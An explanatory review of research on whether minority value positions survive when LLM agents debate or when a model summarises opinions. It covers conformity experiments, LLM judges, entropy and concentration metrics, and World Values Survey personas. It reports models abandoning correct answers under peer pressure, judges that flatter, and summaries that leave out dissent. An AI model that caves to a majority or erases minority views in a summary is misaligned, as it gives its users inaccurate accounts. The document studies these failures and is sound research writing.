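# Measuring whether minority value positions survive when AI agents deliberate or aggregate opinions

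## What it means for a minority value position to survive

Several AI agents can discuss a question before they return one answer, and a single AI system can condense what thousands of people have written into a page. An agent here is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, working under its own instructions and often in an assigned role. On contested questions, the participants differ because they care about different things, and the view held by the fewest participants is the easiest to lose in the process. Researchers have begun to measure how often that happens. Counting who agrees at the end is not enough to show whether a minority view survived, as a small example shows.

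Suppose that seven agents discuss what a city should do about unaffordable housing. Five favour strict rent control, because they put safety and stability first. Two favour looser zoning rules and incentives for builders, because they care most about quick, measurable results. (The options and values are ones that Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, gave to agents in simulated policy debates; the story is invented.) The agents read one another's arguments for three rounds, and the write-up then has all seven behind rent control. Five quite different histories could lie behind that ending:

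- The others persuaded the two. Some argument about rents or building times changed what they think best.
- The two went along. They stated agreement and kept their view, much as people in Solomon Asch's experiments of 1951 often gave up a correct judgement once a unanimous group contradicted them.
- The two wavered at random. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, and an agent may answer the same question differently on a second asking.
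- The two never held the value. The experimenter wrote it into their instructions, but it had no part in their choice of deregulation or in anything they argued afterwards.
- A summary left them out. Both still favour deregulation, and the model that wrote up the discussion reported a consensus.

A minority agent has clearly abandoned something only if it was persuaded, and even then it may have given up only an option. Sela uses the term artificial consensus for agents that converge on one option regardless of their assigned values, and suggests two causes. One is that agents running on the same model share its training and leanings, whatever their instructions. The other, which Sela calls debate capture, is that agents with a minority value find the majority's arguments compelling and drop their assigned view. The final tally looks the same in both cases, but if the agents shared leanings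 from the start, there was hardly a minority to lose. Any claim of loss therefore first requires evidence of instantiation, meaning that the agent expressed its assigned value when first deployed.

### Positions, values and the places where they survive

A position is the option or verdict that an agent states, such as "rent control". A value is the principle behind the position, which either the agent gives as its reason or the experimenter assigns. A minority value position is a position and its value together, when fewer participants start with that position than with the leading one.

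An agent's position can change while its value stays the same, and the reverse can also happen. An agent that favors deregulation because it wants quick results might switch to rent control after reading that zoning reform takes a decade to add homes. It changes its position because it still holds the same value. Another agent might favor deregulation in every round while its reasons shift from quick results to the rights of landowners, and a vote count would record no change.

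A position can also survive in its holders, in the record or in the outcome. It survives in its holders if the two agents still state it and give their reason for it, and in the record if the transcript or summary shows that somebody held it and why. It survives in the outcome if the final decision includes some part of it, such as a faster building permit alongside the rent cap. Survival in one of these places doesn't guarantee survival in another. After an ordinary vote of five to two, the losers keep their view and the minutes list it, but the decision goes against it. This is override, and it isn't a defect in itself, because any vote on a divided question overrides somebody. The record can also leave out a position that its holders still state. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that summaries by language models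 often underrepresent minority viewpoints.

In deliberation, participants see one another's statements and may revise their own, while aggregation uses a rule or a model to turn many positions into one output. Researchers disagree about whether a change of mind counts as a loss. Enríquez and colleagues hold that deliberation is meant to change people's preferences as they reflect and justify themselves to each other, so they see a minority that changes its view for good reasons as a success. Sela treats convergence in a policy simulation as a failure, because the simulation exists to map where different values lead. The answer depends largely on whom the agent represents. If the two agents speak for residents who want more building, an argument that wins over the agents has not persuaded the residents, however good it is.

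### Debates with an answer key

The usual method for making agents talk to each other is multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* as a way to get more accurate answers out of a language model. Several copies of the model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers in its prompt and is asked to update its own. This repeats over several rounds, with the aim of reaching a single common answer. With three agents and two rounds, on a ChatGPT-based model, accuracy rose from 67.0% for a single agent to 81.8% in arithmetic, and from 77.0% to 85.0% on grade-school word problems.

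Some of the agent behavior that improves factual writing would hurt a debate about housing. Du and colleagues found that their agents were "agreeable", perhaps as a result of training on human feedback, and that the group almost always converged. When the agents wrote biographies of computer scientists, they tended to disagree about facts the model was unsure of, and to omit them. This improves a biography, because the doubtful facts are often false. But if agents debating housing omit whatever they disagree about, they will leave out the minority's case.

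It is also unclear how much debate contributes. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) separates the effect of voting from that of debate. In a plain vote, the system returns the most frequent of the agents' independent answers. In a debate, the agents first revise their answers over one or more rounds, reading their neighbours' previous answers each time, and then vote. Across seven benchmarks, with five agents running the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the plain vote averaged 76.9% correct, the best debate variant 73.8% and a single agent 72.1%. Choi and colleagues also analysed an idealised agent whose belief consists of a weight for each possible answer, and which adds one to a weight whenever a neighbour gives that answer. They proved that the agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round, which makes the belief a martingale. This result holds on average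 over many debates. In a single debate, the belief can still move far towards or away from the minority's answer, even though these idealised agents only count answers and do not consider arguments.

Every question in these studies has a reference answer, so a minority's loss can be scored as a failure only when the minority was right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) put 1,754 questions from six benchmarks to three agents, running on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents answered alone and then debated for two rounds. They were still split two to one at the end on 686 questions (39.1%), and the lone agent was right on 175 of those (25.5%). That share ranged from 14.0% on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, to 47.0% on a set of commonsense questions. All 175 cases are overrides, in which the lone agent held its answer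 to the end and was outvoted. The count excludes cases where an agent with the right answer gave way during the debate and all three ended in agreement.

Always siding with the minority would lower accuracy, since by He and colleagues' count the lone agent's answer would correct 175 wrong answers but spoil 511 right ones. GPT-4o, reading the debate logs as a referee, corrected 70 and spoiled 94, which is also worse than keeping the majority vote. A small statistical classifier, trained on signs such as which side's reasoning won endorsements, corrected 39 and spoiled 9. Its designers chose a separate threshold for each dataset, including some very small datasets, and they concede that part of the gain may be luck.

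Comparing agents' reasoning can recover more of the correct minority answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, examined questions that the majority got wrong and a minority got right. A majority vote scores zero on these by definition. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model that compared the rival lines of reasoning at the point where they diverged recovered the correct answer to 65.35% of such questions. But the model compares them by checking arithmetic, stated facts and logical steps, and two agents can rank safety and quick results differently without either making a mistake in any of these.

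When the correct answer is known, researchers can track individual agents as easily as groups. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles about truth-tellers, liars and spies. Agents that began a round of debate in a correct majority finished it correct more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority left it 34.4% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.6% of the time with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

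The key also makes it possible to distinguish resisting wrong answers from accepting correct ones, a distinction that work on values needs. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, had 23 open-weight models answer alone, then told each model that its peers unanimously agreed on a different answer. When the peers were wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall. Hussain and Nielbo define resistance as keeping a correct answer when peers are wrong, and receptivity as adopting the peers' correct answer after making a mistake. Instructions that made models harder to sway mostly increased resistance but reduced receptivity. The strongest method from earlier work raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points and lowered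 receptivity by 15.3 points. A test that used only wrong peers would therefore give a high score to a model that never changes its answer.

Neither score can be computed without an answer key, and nobody can mark rent control as correct. An agent that keeps supporting deregulation against five peers may be faithful to its value or merely inflexible, and one that switches may have learned something or given in to pressure. The housing debate has no equivalent of the 25.5% that He and colleagues report, so a test on values has to get its evidence from its design.

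### What a test has to contain

Any such test needs a starting position, an exposure, a way to read the later position, and a comparison condition.

An experimenter can assign each agent's starting position or ask the agent for it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigns each agent a yes-or-no stance along with part of the facts. This gives the experimenter full control over who is in the minority, but being told to hold a view is a poor substitute for holding it. Hussain and Nielbo first asked each model alone. This yields the model's own answer, but the experimenter must then accept whatever minorities occur or script the peers' answers.

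The exposure is whatever an agent reads from the others between the two measurements of its position, and small differences in it matter. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, a single wrong peer overturned 11.2% of correct MMLU answers, about half the rate for a unanimous group of four. Compared with peers who gave only an answer, those who added a one-line reason were slightly more effective and those who claimed to be certain were less effective. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), ten peers often had no more effect than five. All the frontier models tested conformed, readily when the group's answer was similar to their own and hardly at all when it was very different. A low rate of yielding would therefore mean something different when the group favours a similar housing policy than when it favours the opposite one.

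To measure the agent's later position, the experimenter can ask it to choose again or have someone label what it wrote. Both methods capture only what the agent states, and in *Silent Dissent* (2026) some models that yielded to a majority still carried traces of their original premise. The comparison condition repeats the procedure without the exposure. In the simplest version, the no-peer control, an agent answers again without seeing any other agent's answer. Wan and colleagues ran their agents for three rounds without interaction for the same purpose.

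### The language model as judge

Discussions among agents produce far more text than people can read, so an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label or score what other models wrote, does most of the labelling. Wan and colleagues use one after each round to extract every agent's stance and the facts it mentions. A judge can pick out a yes or a no fairly easily, but deciding whether a value still influences a paragraph of argument is much harder.

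Sela gave that harder task to Claude Sonnet 4. The judge received the name and definition of an agent's assigned value and the agent's reasoning, but not its vote, and scored from 0 to 1 how far the reasoning relied on the value. When Sela had 70 assessments rescored, 86% of the new scores were within 0.2 of the originals. Scores from a second judge, GPT-5.2, correlated with the first judge's at 0.74 in a child-welfare scenario and 0.88 in the housing scenario. The scores are therefore reasonably repeatable and don't depend on the quirks of one model. However, two language models can still misread the reasoning in the same way, and neither check compares the scores with human ones.

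Sela also points out a weakness in how a judge scores reasoning. An agent with a safety value that argues for an established programme will use words like "stable" and "proven", which belong to the definition of its value. When the same agent argues for deregulation, the connection to safety is harder to make, so it may score lower even if its reasoning is just as faithful to the value. Minority value positions are likely to involve unusual pairings of value and option, and a judge could mark them down for being unusual.

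Wu and colleagues list other, better-known biases: a preference for long answers, a preference for answers in a particular position, and a tendency to flatter. Experimenters can guard against the effect of order by having the judge compare each pair of statements in both orders and counting only matching verdicts, as in *Habermolt* (2026), a system in which AI representatives deliberate for people. This method doesn't address length or flattery.

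### Stance entropy, and a swap that it misses

Once every agent has a label, the experimenter needs a number for the group. A common choice is stance entropy, which measures how evenly the positions are spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents that hold position i, and the sum runs over all positions with at least one holder. If all agents agree, H is zero. With two positions, H has a maximum of 1 bit, reached at an even split, and with three positions the maximum is about 1.585 bits. For the seven agents at the start of the housing debate, the shares are 5/7 and 2/7, so H is 0.347 + 0.516 = 0.863 bits. If one of the two minority agents joins the majority, the split becomes six to one and H falls to 0.592 bits.

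The formula's result depends on the base of the logarithm. Sela uses base 2. Wan and colleagues write the same formula with a plain "log", which often means the natural logarithm. With the natural logarithm, a five-to-two split gives 0.598, which a reader assuming base 2 would mistake for a six-to-one split.

A more serious limitation is that the formula contains only shares and no names. Suppose that both supporters of deregulation go over to rent control during the debate, and that two supporters of rent control go the other way:

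| Agents | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | rent control | rent control |
| 4, 5 | rent control | deregulation |
| 6, 7 | deregulation | rent control |
| Stance entropy | 0.863 bits | 0.863 bits |

Four of the seven agents have changed sides, including both of the original minority holders, but the entropy is exactly the same. It would also be the same if agents 6 and 7 had persuaded three of the others and turned their minority of two into a majority of five.

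Tracking each agent by name fixes this. Retention, the share of a position's original holders who still hold it, is zero out of two in the table. But retaining a position is different from retaining a value. Agents 4 and 5 started out valuing safety and stability, and they may now favour deregulation because they believe that a larger supply of homes protects tenants. Deregulation would then have the same number of supporters as before, but possibly none who support it because they value quick results.

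## Policy simulations with assigned values: the AI Council

Sela's AI Council tests whether agents assigned different values still disagree at the end of a policy debate. A separate model also checks whether each agent's reasoning follows from its assigned value, which tracks values more closely than a vote count does. However, the design makes it hard to tell whether the disagreement comes from the values or from the underlying models.

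### How a deliberation runs

Three agents, called champions, debate over several rounds, each arguing for one of three policy options. Seven other agents, the evaluators, then rank the options without seeing one another's rankings. Finally, the judge described earlier scores each evaluator's reasoning from 0 to 1, a score Sela calls coherence. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, is more capable than any model in the debate.

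Performance Focus, Risk Tolerance, Pragmatism and Simplicity Preference have one evaluator each, and the remaining three evaluators share Security Focus. A sixth value, Creativity, has no evaluator of its own. Options that appeal to Security Focus therefore have an advantage in every condition.

One scenario concerns how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with keeping children safe. The options are an intensive programme with small caseloads and frequent home visits, placement outside the home, and standard practice with large caseloads. The first is clearly the most attractive because it offers each family more resources. The other scenario concerns the housing crisis, and the options are rent control, deregulation with incentives for builders, and public housing paid for by new taxes. None of these is obviously better than the others.

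Sela ran each scenario 25 times with all ten agents using the small open model Mistral-7B, so that only their instructions differed. In another 35 runs per scenario, each of the seven evaluators used a different small model that Sela had matched to its value, and the champions also used their own assigned models. The total was 120 deliberations.

### First-choice concentration

Sela's main measure counts only each evaluator's top-ranked option. With N evaluators, K options and v votes for the leading option, first-choice concentration is:

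FCC = (v − N/K) / (N − N/K)

N/K is the number of votes each option would get in an even split. An even split scores 0%, and unanimity scores 100%.

The formula printed in the paper rounds N/K down to a whole number. With seven evaluators and three options, N/K becomes 2 instead of 2.333, so a leading option with three votes would score (3 − 2)/(7 − 2), or 20%. Sela reports 14.3% for this case, which is the result only if N/K is not rounded: (3 − 2.333)/(7 − 2.333) = 0.143. The other reported values also match the unrounded formula.

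| Votes for the leading option | N/K rounded down to 2 | N/K = 2.333 (matches the reported values) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 40.0% | 35.7% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 57.1% |
| 6 | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| 7 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

When all the agents used the same model, concentration averaged 70.9% in child welfare and 46.0% in housing. When each evaluator used a different model, it fell to 46.1% and 22.9%. Both drops were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The concentration formula implies that the leading option's average support fell from about 5.6 of seven votes to 4.5 in child welfare, and from about 4.5 to 3.4 in housing.

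That vote rarely changed the result in child welfare. The intensive programme won all 25 runs with one model and 32 of 35 with several, so the minority was larger in the mixed groups but still usually lost. The result did change in housing. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs with one model, while the mixed groups chose rent control 15 times, public housing 12 times and deregulation 3 times, with 5 ties.

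Evaluators that choose at random could also produce a low concentration. If seven evaluators each picked one of three options at random, the leading option would get 3.68 votes on average, for a concentration of 28.8%. The mixed housing groups scored 22.9%, so their votes were spread more evenly than random votes would be. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result, and the evaluators probably consistently favored different options. The measure can't show where those preferences came from.

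### Weighting votes by coherence

In a third condition, Sela reused the mixed-model runs and gave more weight to evaluators with higher coherence scores. The weights apply to a Borda count, in which a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third choice none. No evaluator changes its ranking, but an evaluator that argues closely from its value has more influence on the total.

| Scenario | One model | A model for each evaluator | The same runs, weighted by coherence |
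|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 40.8% |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 26.6% |

Weighting by coherence lowered concentration in child welfare because some evaluators that most reliably chose the majority option had low coherence scores. The Pragmatism evaluator chose the intensive programme in 94% of runs but had an average coherence of only 0.59. Performance Focus averaged 0.91 and chose that programme in 49% of runs. Giving Pragmatism less weight and Performance Focus more shrinks the majority.

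On housing, the two highest-scoring evaluators, Performance Focus (0.95) and Risk Tolerance (0.86), each chose deregulation in 74% of runs. The two lowest-scoring, Pragmatism (0.63) and Simplicity Preference (0.61), split their votes between rent control and public housing. Because votes were weighted by score, the first pair had a combined weight of 1.81 and the second pair 1.24. Weighting changed the winner in 19 of the 35 housing runs.

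Sela calls this a trade-off between fidelity and diversity. Rewarding faithful reasoning preserves disagreement only if the faithful reasoners disagree. The evidence for the rise in housing is weaker than for the fall in child welfare. Sela tested only for a reduction, and the p-value of 0.96 corresponds to roughly 0.08 in a two-sided test. Part of the rise may also be arithmetic, because when votes are split almost evenly, unequal weights are more likely to create a leader than to remove one.

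A minority value position's influence therefore depends on the model assigned to argue for it. DeepSeek-R1-8B, a reasoning model, represented Performance Focus, and Mistral-7B represented Pragmatism. If the models had been swapped, the weights might have favoured the other side. Sela advises publishing weighted and unweighted results together and treating the gap between them as information.

### How reliable the coherence scores are

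The scores are fairly repeatable. On a second scoring, 86% of them stayed within 0.2 of the original, and a second judge's scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.74 and 0.88. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure of agreement between repeated scorings, was 0.849. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the same reasoning 0.07 higher on average the second time, and its scores were about 0.09 higher than GPT-5.2's.

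Sela counts an evaluator's voice as authentic if it scores at least 0.6, which 80.4% did in child welfare and 75.9% in housing. Pragmatism and Simplicity Preference averaged between 0.59 and 0.63, and rescoring changed a score by 0.124 on average. For those two values, the "authentic" label could easily change between scorings.

The scores are also subject to the vocabulary confound that Sela concedes, in which an option may score higher because the usual arguments for it echo a value's definition. Before the deliberations, Sela had profiled the models by how often they used each value's characteristic words. The models that used more of these words later received lower coherence scores (correlations of −0.83 and −0.94, over only five values), so the judge was evidently doing more than counting keywords. But this check compares models, so it doesn't rule out a confound between options. Deregulation,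 with its incentives for builders, is easy to defend in the language of performance and risk, so the confound could have raised the two scores behind the reversal in housing.

In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, Bo, Hu and Liu (2026) ran debates on land use and school funding. Instead of using a judge, they computed how similar each agent's statement was to its role description. This measure has the same weakness in a stronger form, because an agent can score well by repeating its instructions.

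### Trustworthy tension and suspect agreement

Sela also uses the coherence scores to interpret pairs of values that ought to conflict, such as Security Focus and Risk Tolerance. A pair is a trustworthy tension if both evaluators reason coherently from their values, whether they disagree (authentic disagreement) or agree (genuine agreement). If they agree but at least one has a low score, Sela calls it suspect agreement and takes it as a sign of debate capture. The remaining pairs are partial, meaning that one side's coherence is too low to interpret the exchange.

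| Type of pair | Child welfare | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic disagreement | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| Genuine agreement | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Trustworthy, total | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| Suspect agreement | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| Partial | 23.8% | 47.6% |

Half of the agreement in child welfare was therefore suspect, and a vote count would not distinguish it from the rest. Debate capture is only one possible cause. The evaluator may never have expressed its value, or a small model may have argued badly for a choice that did follow from the value. Three of the six pairs also involve Creativity, for which the Risk Tolerance evaluator has to stand in.

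### Three designs that failed

Sela first tried to reduce artificial consensus with the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgements after reading anonymous feedback. Three versions failed.

In the first version, evaluators read their peers' critiques and switched to whichever option had not been criticized. This was typically a third option that no evaluator had initially supported, so both sides of the original disagreement could disappear. In the second version, each evaluator read only the critique from its natural opponent. Security Focus, for example, read the one from Risk Tolerance. Even one relevant counter-argument was enough to change votes, and a second round led to more reversals. In the third version, evaluators reread only their own reasoning and checked whether it was consistent with their value, and no votes changed in ten runs.

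Sela concludes that models of about 8 billion parameters either hold their position entirely or give it up entirely, with no middle state in which they consider an argument and reject it. The votes can't establish that this middle state is absent, because an agent that weighs a counter-argument and rejects it votes the same way as one that ignores it. Only the agent's reasoning could distinguish the two. The third version resembles a no-peer control, and its votes never changed, which suggests that the reversals in the first two versions were not random wavering. The control is imperfect because an agent that can see its earlier argument may simply repeat it, while an agent answering afresh would have nothing to repeat.

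Because of these failures, Sela kept the evaluators apart in the main experiment. They read the champions' debate but never learned how many other evaluators favoured each option, so the 120 deliberations do not measure how a minority responds to a majority of its peers.

### Do the values cause the disagreement?

The fall in concentration shows that the mixed groups disagreed more after the debate. Sela reports no rankings from before the debate, which would also be needed to show that minority value positions survived it. An evaluator that supports rent control at the end may have favoured it from the start, or the champions may have persuaded it. Similarly, a final vote for deregulation doesn't show that this position survived, because the evaluator may not have held it before the debate.

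Sela tried to separate the effect of the debate from that of the wording by rewriting the three child-welfare options to be more equally attractive. Concentration in the mixed groups was then 48.6%, about the same as before, and Sela concludes that debate capture explains the remaining agreement. But the models could also share a preference for helping families stay together, regardless of the wording. Asking the evaluators to rank the options before the champions spoke would distinguish between these explanations.

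*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) shows what such a ranking can reveal by collecting each agent's private answer before discussion. Groups that mixed models changed more during discussion, mainly because they started with more distinct answers. Once the analysis controlled for those answers, mixing models had no further effect. Mixed groups also start somewhat further apart on policy topics. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reports an average distance of about 9.5 between their agents' survey answers, compared with 6.5 in single-model groups. Sela's mixed groups may therefore have disagreed before the debate began, in which case mixing models did not protect any agent's position during it.

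The two conditions also differ in more than diversity. All the agents in the first run on Mistral-7B, while most of those in the second run on other models. The champions change too, so the evaluators read different arguments. The housing results suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal. When Mistral-7B ran every agent, public housing won 23 of 25 times. In the mixed groups, the Pragmatism evaluator, the only one still running on Mistral-7B, chose public housing in 91% of runs, but it was not the most common choice for any of the other four values. In child welfare, the Pragmatism evaluator was again the one that most often chose the option that had won every single-model run. One would expect this pattern if Mistral-7B favored certain policies almost regardless of its assigned value. Replacing it would then lower concentration even if no evaluator followed its value more faithfully.

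Research on accuracy has had the same difficulty separating the effect of a group's diversity from the effect of its membership. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debate teams of strong small models averaged 93.7% correct and teams of weak ones averaged 75.6%. The mixed teams' scores matched what their members' individual strength predicted, so diversity itself did not explain the results.

A fairer test would compare each mixed group with single-model groups of every model in it. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) did this for idea generation and found that mixed groups produced more varied ideas than any single-model group. This result favours Sela's explanation. But mixing does not always increase disagreement. When *DiscoUQ* (2026) switched two of five agents from Qwen3.5-27B to Llama-3.1-8B, the share of questions with any disagreement fell from 53.0% to 45.6%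 on one benchmark and from 54.3% to 49.2% on another.

Even if mixed groups disagreed more than every single-model group, the cause might be the models rather than the values. If each of the seven models had a favourite housing policy and stuck to it whatever its instructions, every single-model group would be nearly unanimous and every mixed group divided. The three Security Focus evaluators give limited evidence on this, since they share one value but run on three different models. If the value determined the choice, they should have voted alike, but their most common choice, rent control, accounted for only 67% of cases. Two of the models could have always chosen rent control and the third never, in which case the disagreement among them would come entirely from the models. Alternatively, all three could have chosen it about two times in three.

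Separating a model's ability from its fit with a value would require rotating the values, so that each model argues from each of them. Sela acknowledges this and says that such a design was not feasible with this pool of seven models. Until somebody runs it, it seems right to interpret Sela's results as cautiously as *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) interprets its own. In that system, one model judges online posts from five perspectives, such as preventing harm and protecting free expression. The paper treats disagreement between the perspectives as a sign that a decision is sensitive to the prompt, not as proof of human-like differences in values.

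Sela also makes the broader claim that mixing models reduces agreement on questions of value but not on questions with a correct answer, because evidence leads every model towards the same correct answer. To support the claim about questions with a correct answer, Sela cites Zhou and Chen's paper on a system called A-HMAD, but its abstract reports accuracy gains of 4 to 6 percentage points and does not mention convergence. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) provides better support. In its debates on questions with known answers, teams mixing two models of 7 or 8 billion parameters conformed to their peers about as often as single-model teams did.

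The procedures also differ. Agents in *The Cost of Consensus* read one another's answers, while Sela's evaluators work alone after hearing the champions. The evaluators may have kept disagreeing because they never saw a majority to join, not because the question was about values. Testing both kinds of question under the same procedure would settle this.

### Systems that report disagreement as a result

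A system can avoid forcing agents to agree, since their agreement is so hard to interpret. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for policymakers that treats non-convergence as a "first-class explainable output". Each agent receives a demographic identity and an ethical framework. The agents then exchange proposals and objections under formal rules, and the system records which argument attacks which. An objection must quote the argument it targets, and an unanswered objection counts as conceded. A proposal survives only if the arguments that contradict it can be reconciled. The surviving proposals can then be evaluated in several reports, each based on a different value system.

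A policymaker who reads such a record could see why the supporters of deregulation held out, even if rent control prevailed. But the rule on unanswered objections makes a position's survival depend partly on its agent's ability to keep up, which could hurt a lone agent facing several opponents. And Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that a voice missing from the initial list of participants cannot be recovered later. They do not report how often minority positions survive under this design.

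Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, measured whether disagreement remained visible. Their system helps residents examine disputes over new data centres. Two personas, an Environmental Advocate and a Corporate Executive, interpret the same evidence in turn, and the second sees the first's response. To measure what they call Non-Collapse, an LLM judge decides whether the two responses differ meaningfully in interpretation, framing or emphasis, or merely restate the same view.

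With GPT-4o as judge, the personas remained distinct on 11 of 12 questions when the advocate spoke first and on 9 of 12 when the executive did. With GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, as judge, the count was 10 of 12 in both orders, so the apparent effect of speaking order may have come from the judge. In a small human check, two people agreed with each other on 7 of 8 exchanges. GPT-6 Astra matched 15 of their 16 labels, and GPT-4o matched 13.

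These rates are high, but the personas had instructions to challenge each other and not to seek consensus. Non-Collapse therefore mostly shows that GPT-4o mini, which played both personas, can maintain two assigned roles for a short exchange. It doesn't test whether a minority would hold its position under pressure to agree, and there was no minority, since each side had one persona.

Keeping the roles distinct also made answers less complete. Alone, the Corporate Executive answered only 85.2% of the sub-questions for which the system had retrieved evidence, because it left out evidence that conflicted with its priorities. Exchanges between the two personas brought coverage back up to between 96.3% and 100%. When 15 people tried the system, one complained that the personas seemed to have reached their conclusions before looking at the information. Another took agreement between the personas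 as a sign that a claim was credible. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues consider such agreement a weak signal, since both personas run on the same model and read the same evidence.

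## Personas built from the World Values Survey

Sela's AI Council could not distinguish values that evaluators lost from values that they never expressed. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) measured the two separately. They gave language-model agents the value profiles of real survey respondents and had them hold a series of conversations. They compared what each agent argued in its first two conversations with its assigned profile, then looked for changes over its whole history. Many agents did not match their profiles at the start, and few changed afterwards.

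### Two dimensions of value

The World Values Survey has collected people's views on religion, family, work and politics in many countries since the early 1980s. Its seventh wave included about 290 questions and some 90,000 people in 66 countries. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condense ten of the answers into two dimensions. According to *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the scale from traditional to secular-rational values measures how important religious doctrine is in a society, and the scale from survival to self-expression values measures how far people plan their lives independently of obligations to kin. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten items, which include the importance of God, abortion, national pride, trust in other people and signing petitions.

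The map averages these scores over a whole country. Atif and colleagues instead place each respondent at either pole or in the middle of each dimension, which gives nine profiles, such as Traditional/Survival or Balanced/Balanced. They also describe the poles more broadly, with Traditional covering religion, family and authority, and Survival covering economic and physical security. "Autonomy" appears in their descriptions of both Secular-Rational and Self-Expression, so one argument could count towards both.

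The profiles are rough descriptions of people. *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (Alemán and Woods, 2016) found little evidence that either dimension exists as a consistent orientation in the public. An agent that departs from its profile may therefore still resemble the respondent. This matters a good deal for simulating a population, but less for testing instantiation, which only measures whether an agent expresses the values in its instructions.

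### How the conversations worked

Atif and colleagues drew about 1,200 respondents at random from eight cultural regions and gave each persona a name, a 100-word biography, a value profile and a communication style. The randomly assigned style combined high or low persuasiveness with high or low receptiveness. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, a small open-weight model, played the personas from identical prompts.

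The personas belonged to five occupational groups, each with three topics. Farm workers, for example, discussed limits on water use, and students discussed the cost of higher education. Each agent talked privately with a randomly chosen partner from another cultural background about a claim posted in their group. Before every reply, the agent had to infer its partner's values, rate the partner's case, choose whether to adapt, maintain its stance or reject the argument, and consider whether to take on some of the partner's values. Replies could be no longer than 30 words. The agents held 3,895 conversations of about ten turns, and each agent took part in six on average.

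After each conversation, a model wrote a summary for each agent's memory. The summary recorded the agent's arguments and decisions, any change in its stance, and the likely effect on each value dimension. Later prompts included these summaries so that the influence of many partners could accumulate.

However, the prompt for every turn also repeated the agent's assigned values and described values as "deeply ingrained" and changing only with time and repeated engagement, so the agents were partly instructed to show low drift. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports less stability in long dialogues, where models' measured personality traits moved away from the assigned persona and towards those of the same model without a persona.

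### Instantiation and retention

Besides instantiation, Atif and colleagues measure retention, meaning whether a profile, once expressed, is still recognisable after repeated discussions. An LLM judge, Gemini-3-Flash, read the conversations and rated each agent on each dimension, using a five-point scale that runs from strongly one pole to strongly the other, with "balanced" in the middle. Under strict scoring, an agent assigned Traditional values passes only if the judge labels it as leaning or strongly Traditional. Lenient scoring also accepts "balanced".

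| Model | Expressed its values at the outset: strict | Lenient | Drifted later: strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

Under strict scoring, more than half of the personas failed at the outset with every model, and 2 to 6% drifted later. But under lenient scoring, slightly more than half of GPT-4o's personas passed. Each model has a single score for two dimensions, so an agent presumably had to match on both to pass. If so, the failure may be milder than it sounds, because an agent with an independent two-in-three chance of matching on each dimension would pass only 44% of the time.

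Any test with assigned values overstates the loss if it counts values that its agents never expressed. Suppose an experimenter assigns values to 1,000 agents running on Gemma-4-E4B, lets them talk, and counts a value as abandoned if the agent's arguments don't show it at the end. At the strict rates above, 679 of the agents would not have expressed their values at the start, and only 64 would have changed in either direction after that. The experimenter would report that several hundred agents had abandoned their values, when nearly all of those agents had never argued from them.

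The drift rates may understate how often agents lost their values, because they are percentages of all personas, including the many that had expressed nothing they could retain. If all the drift occurred among agents that passed the strict test at the outset, the share of those agents that lost their values would be 4.3% for GPT-4o, 8.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 19.9% for Gemma-4-E4B. These are upper limits, since some of the drifting agents had probably failed the test already. But a loss of one in five would be much harder to call stability than a drift of 6%, and only a separate count for agents that instantiated their values can show which figure is more accurate.

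### Persuasive style and demographic details

In a logistic regression by Atif and colleagues, a persuasive style was the strongest predictor of a persona failing at the outset in all three models. It multiplied the odds of failing by about 3.3 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B and by 5.0 for GPT-4o. A persona that would otherwise fail half the time would therefore fail about 77% of the time with the first two models and 83% with GPT-4o. Because the researchers assigned styles at random, the personas' backgrounds are unlikely to explain this.

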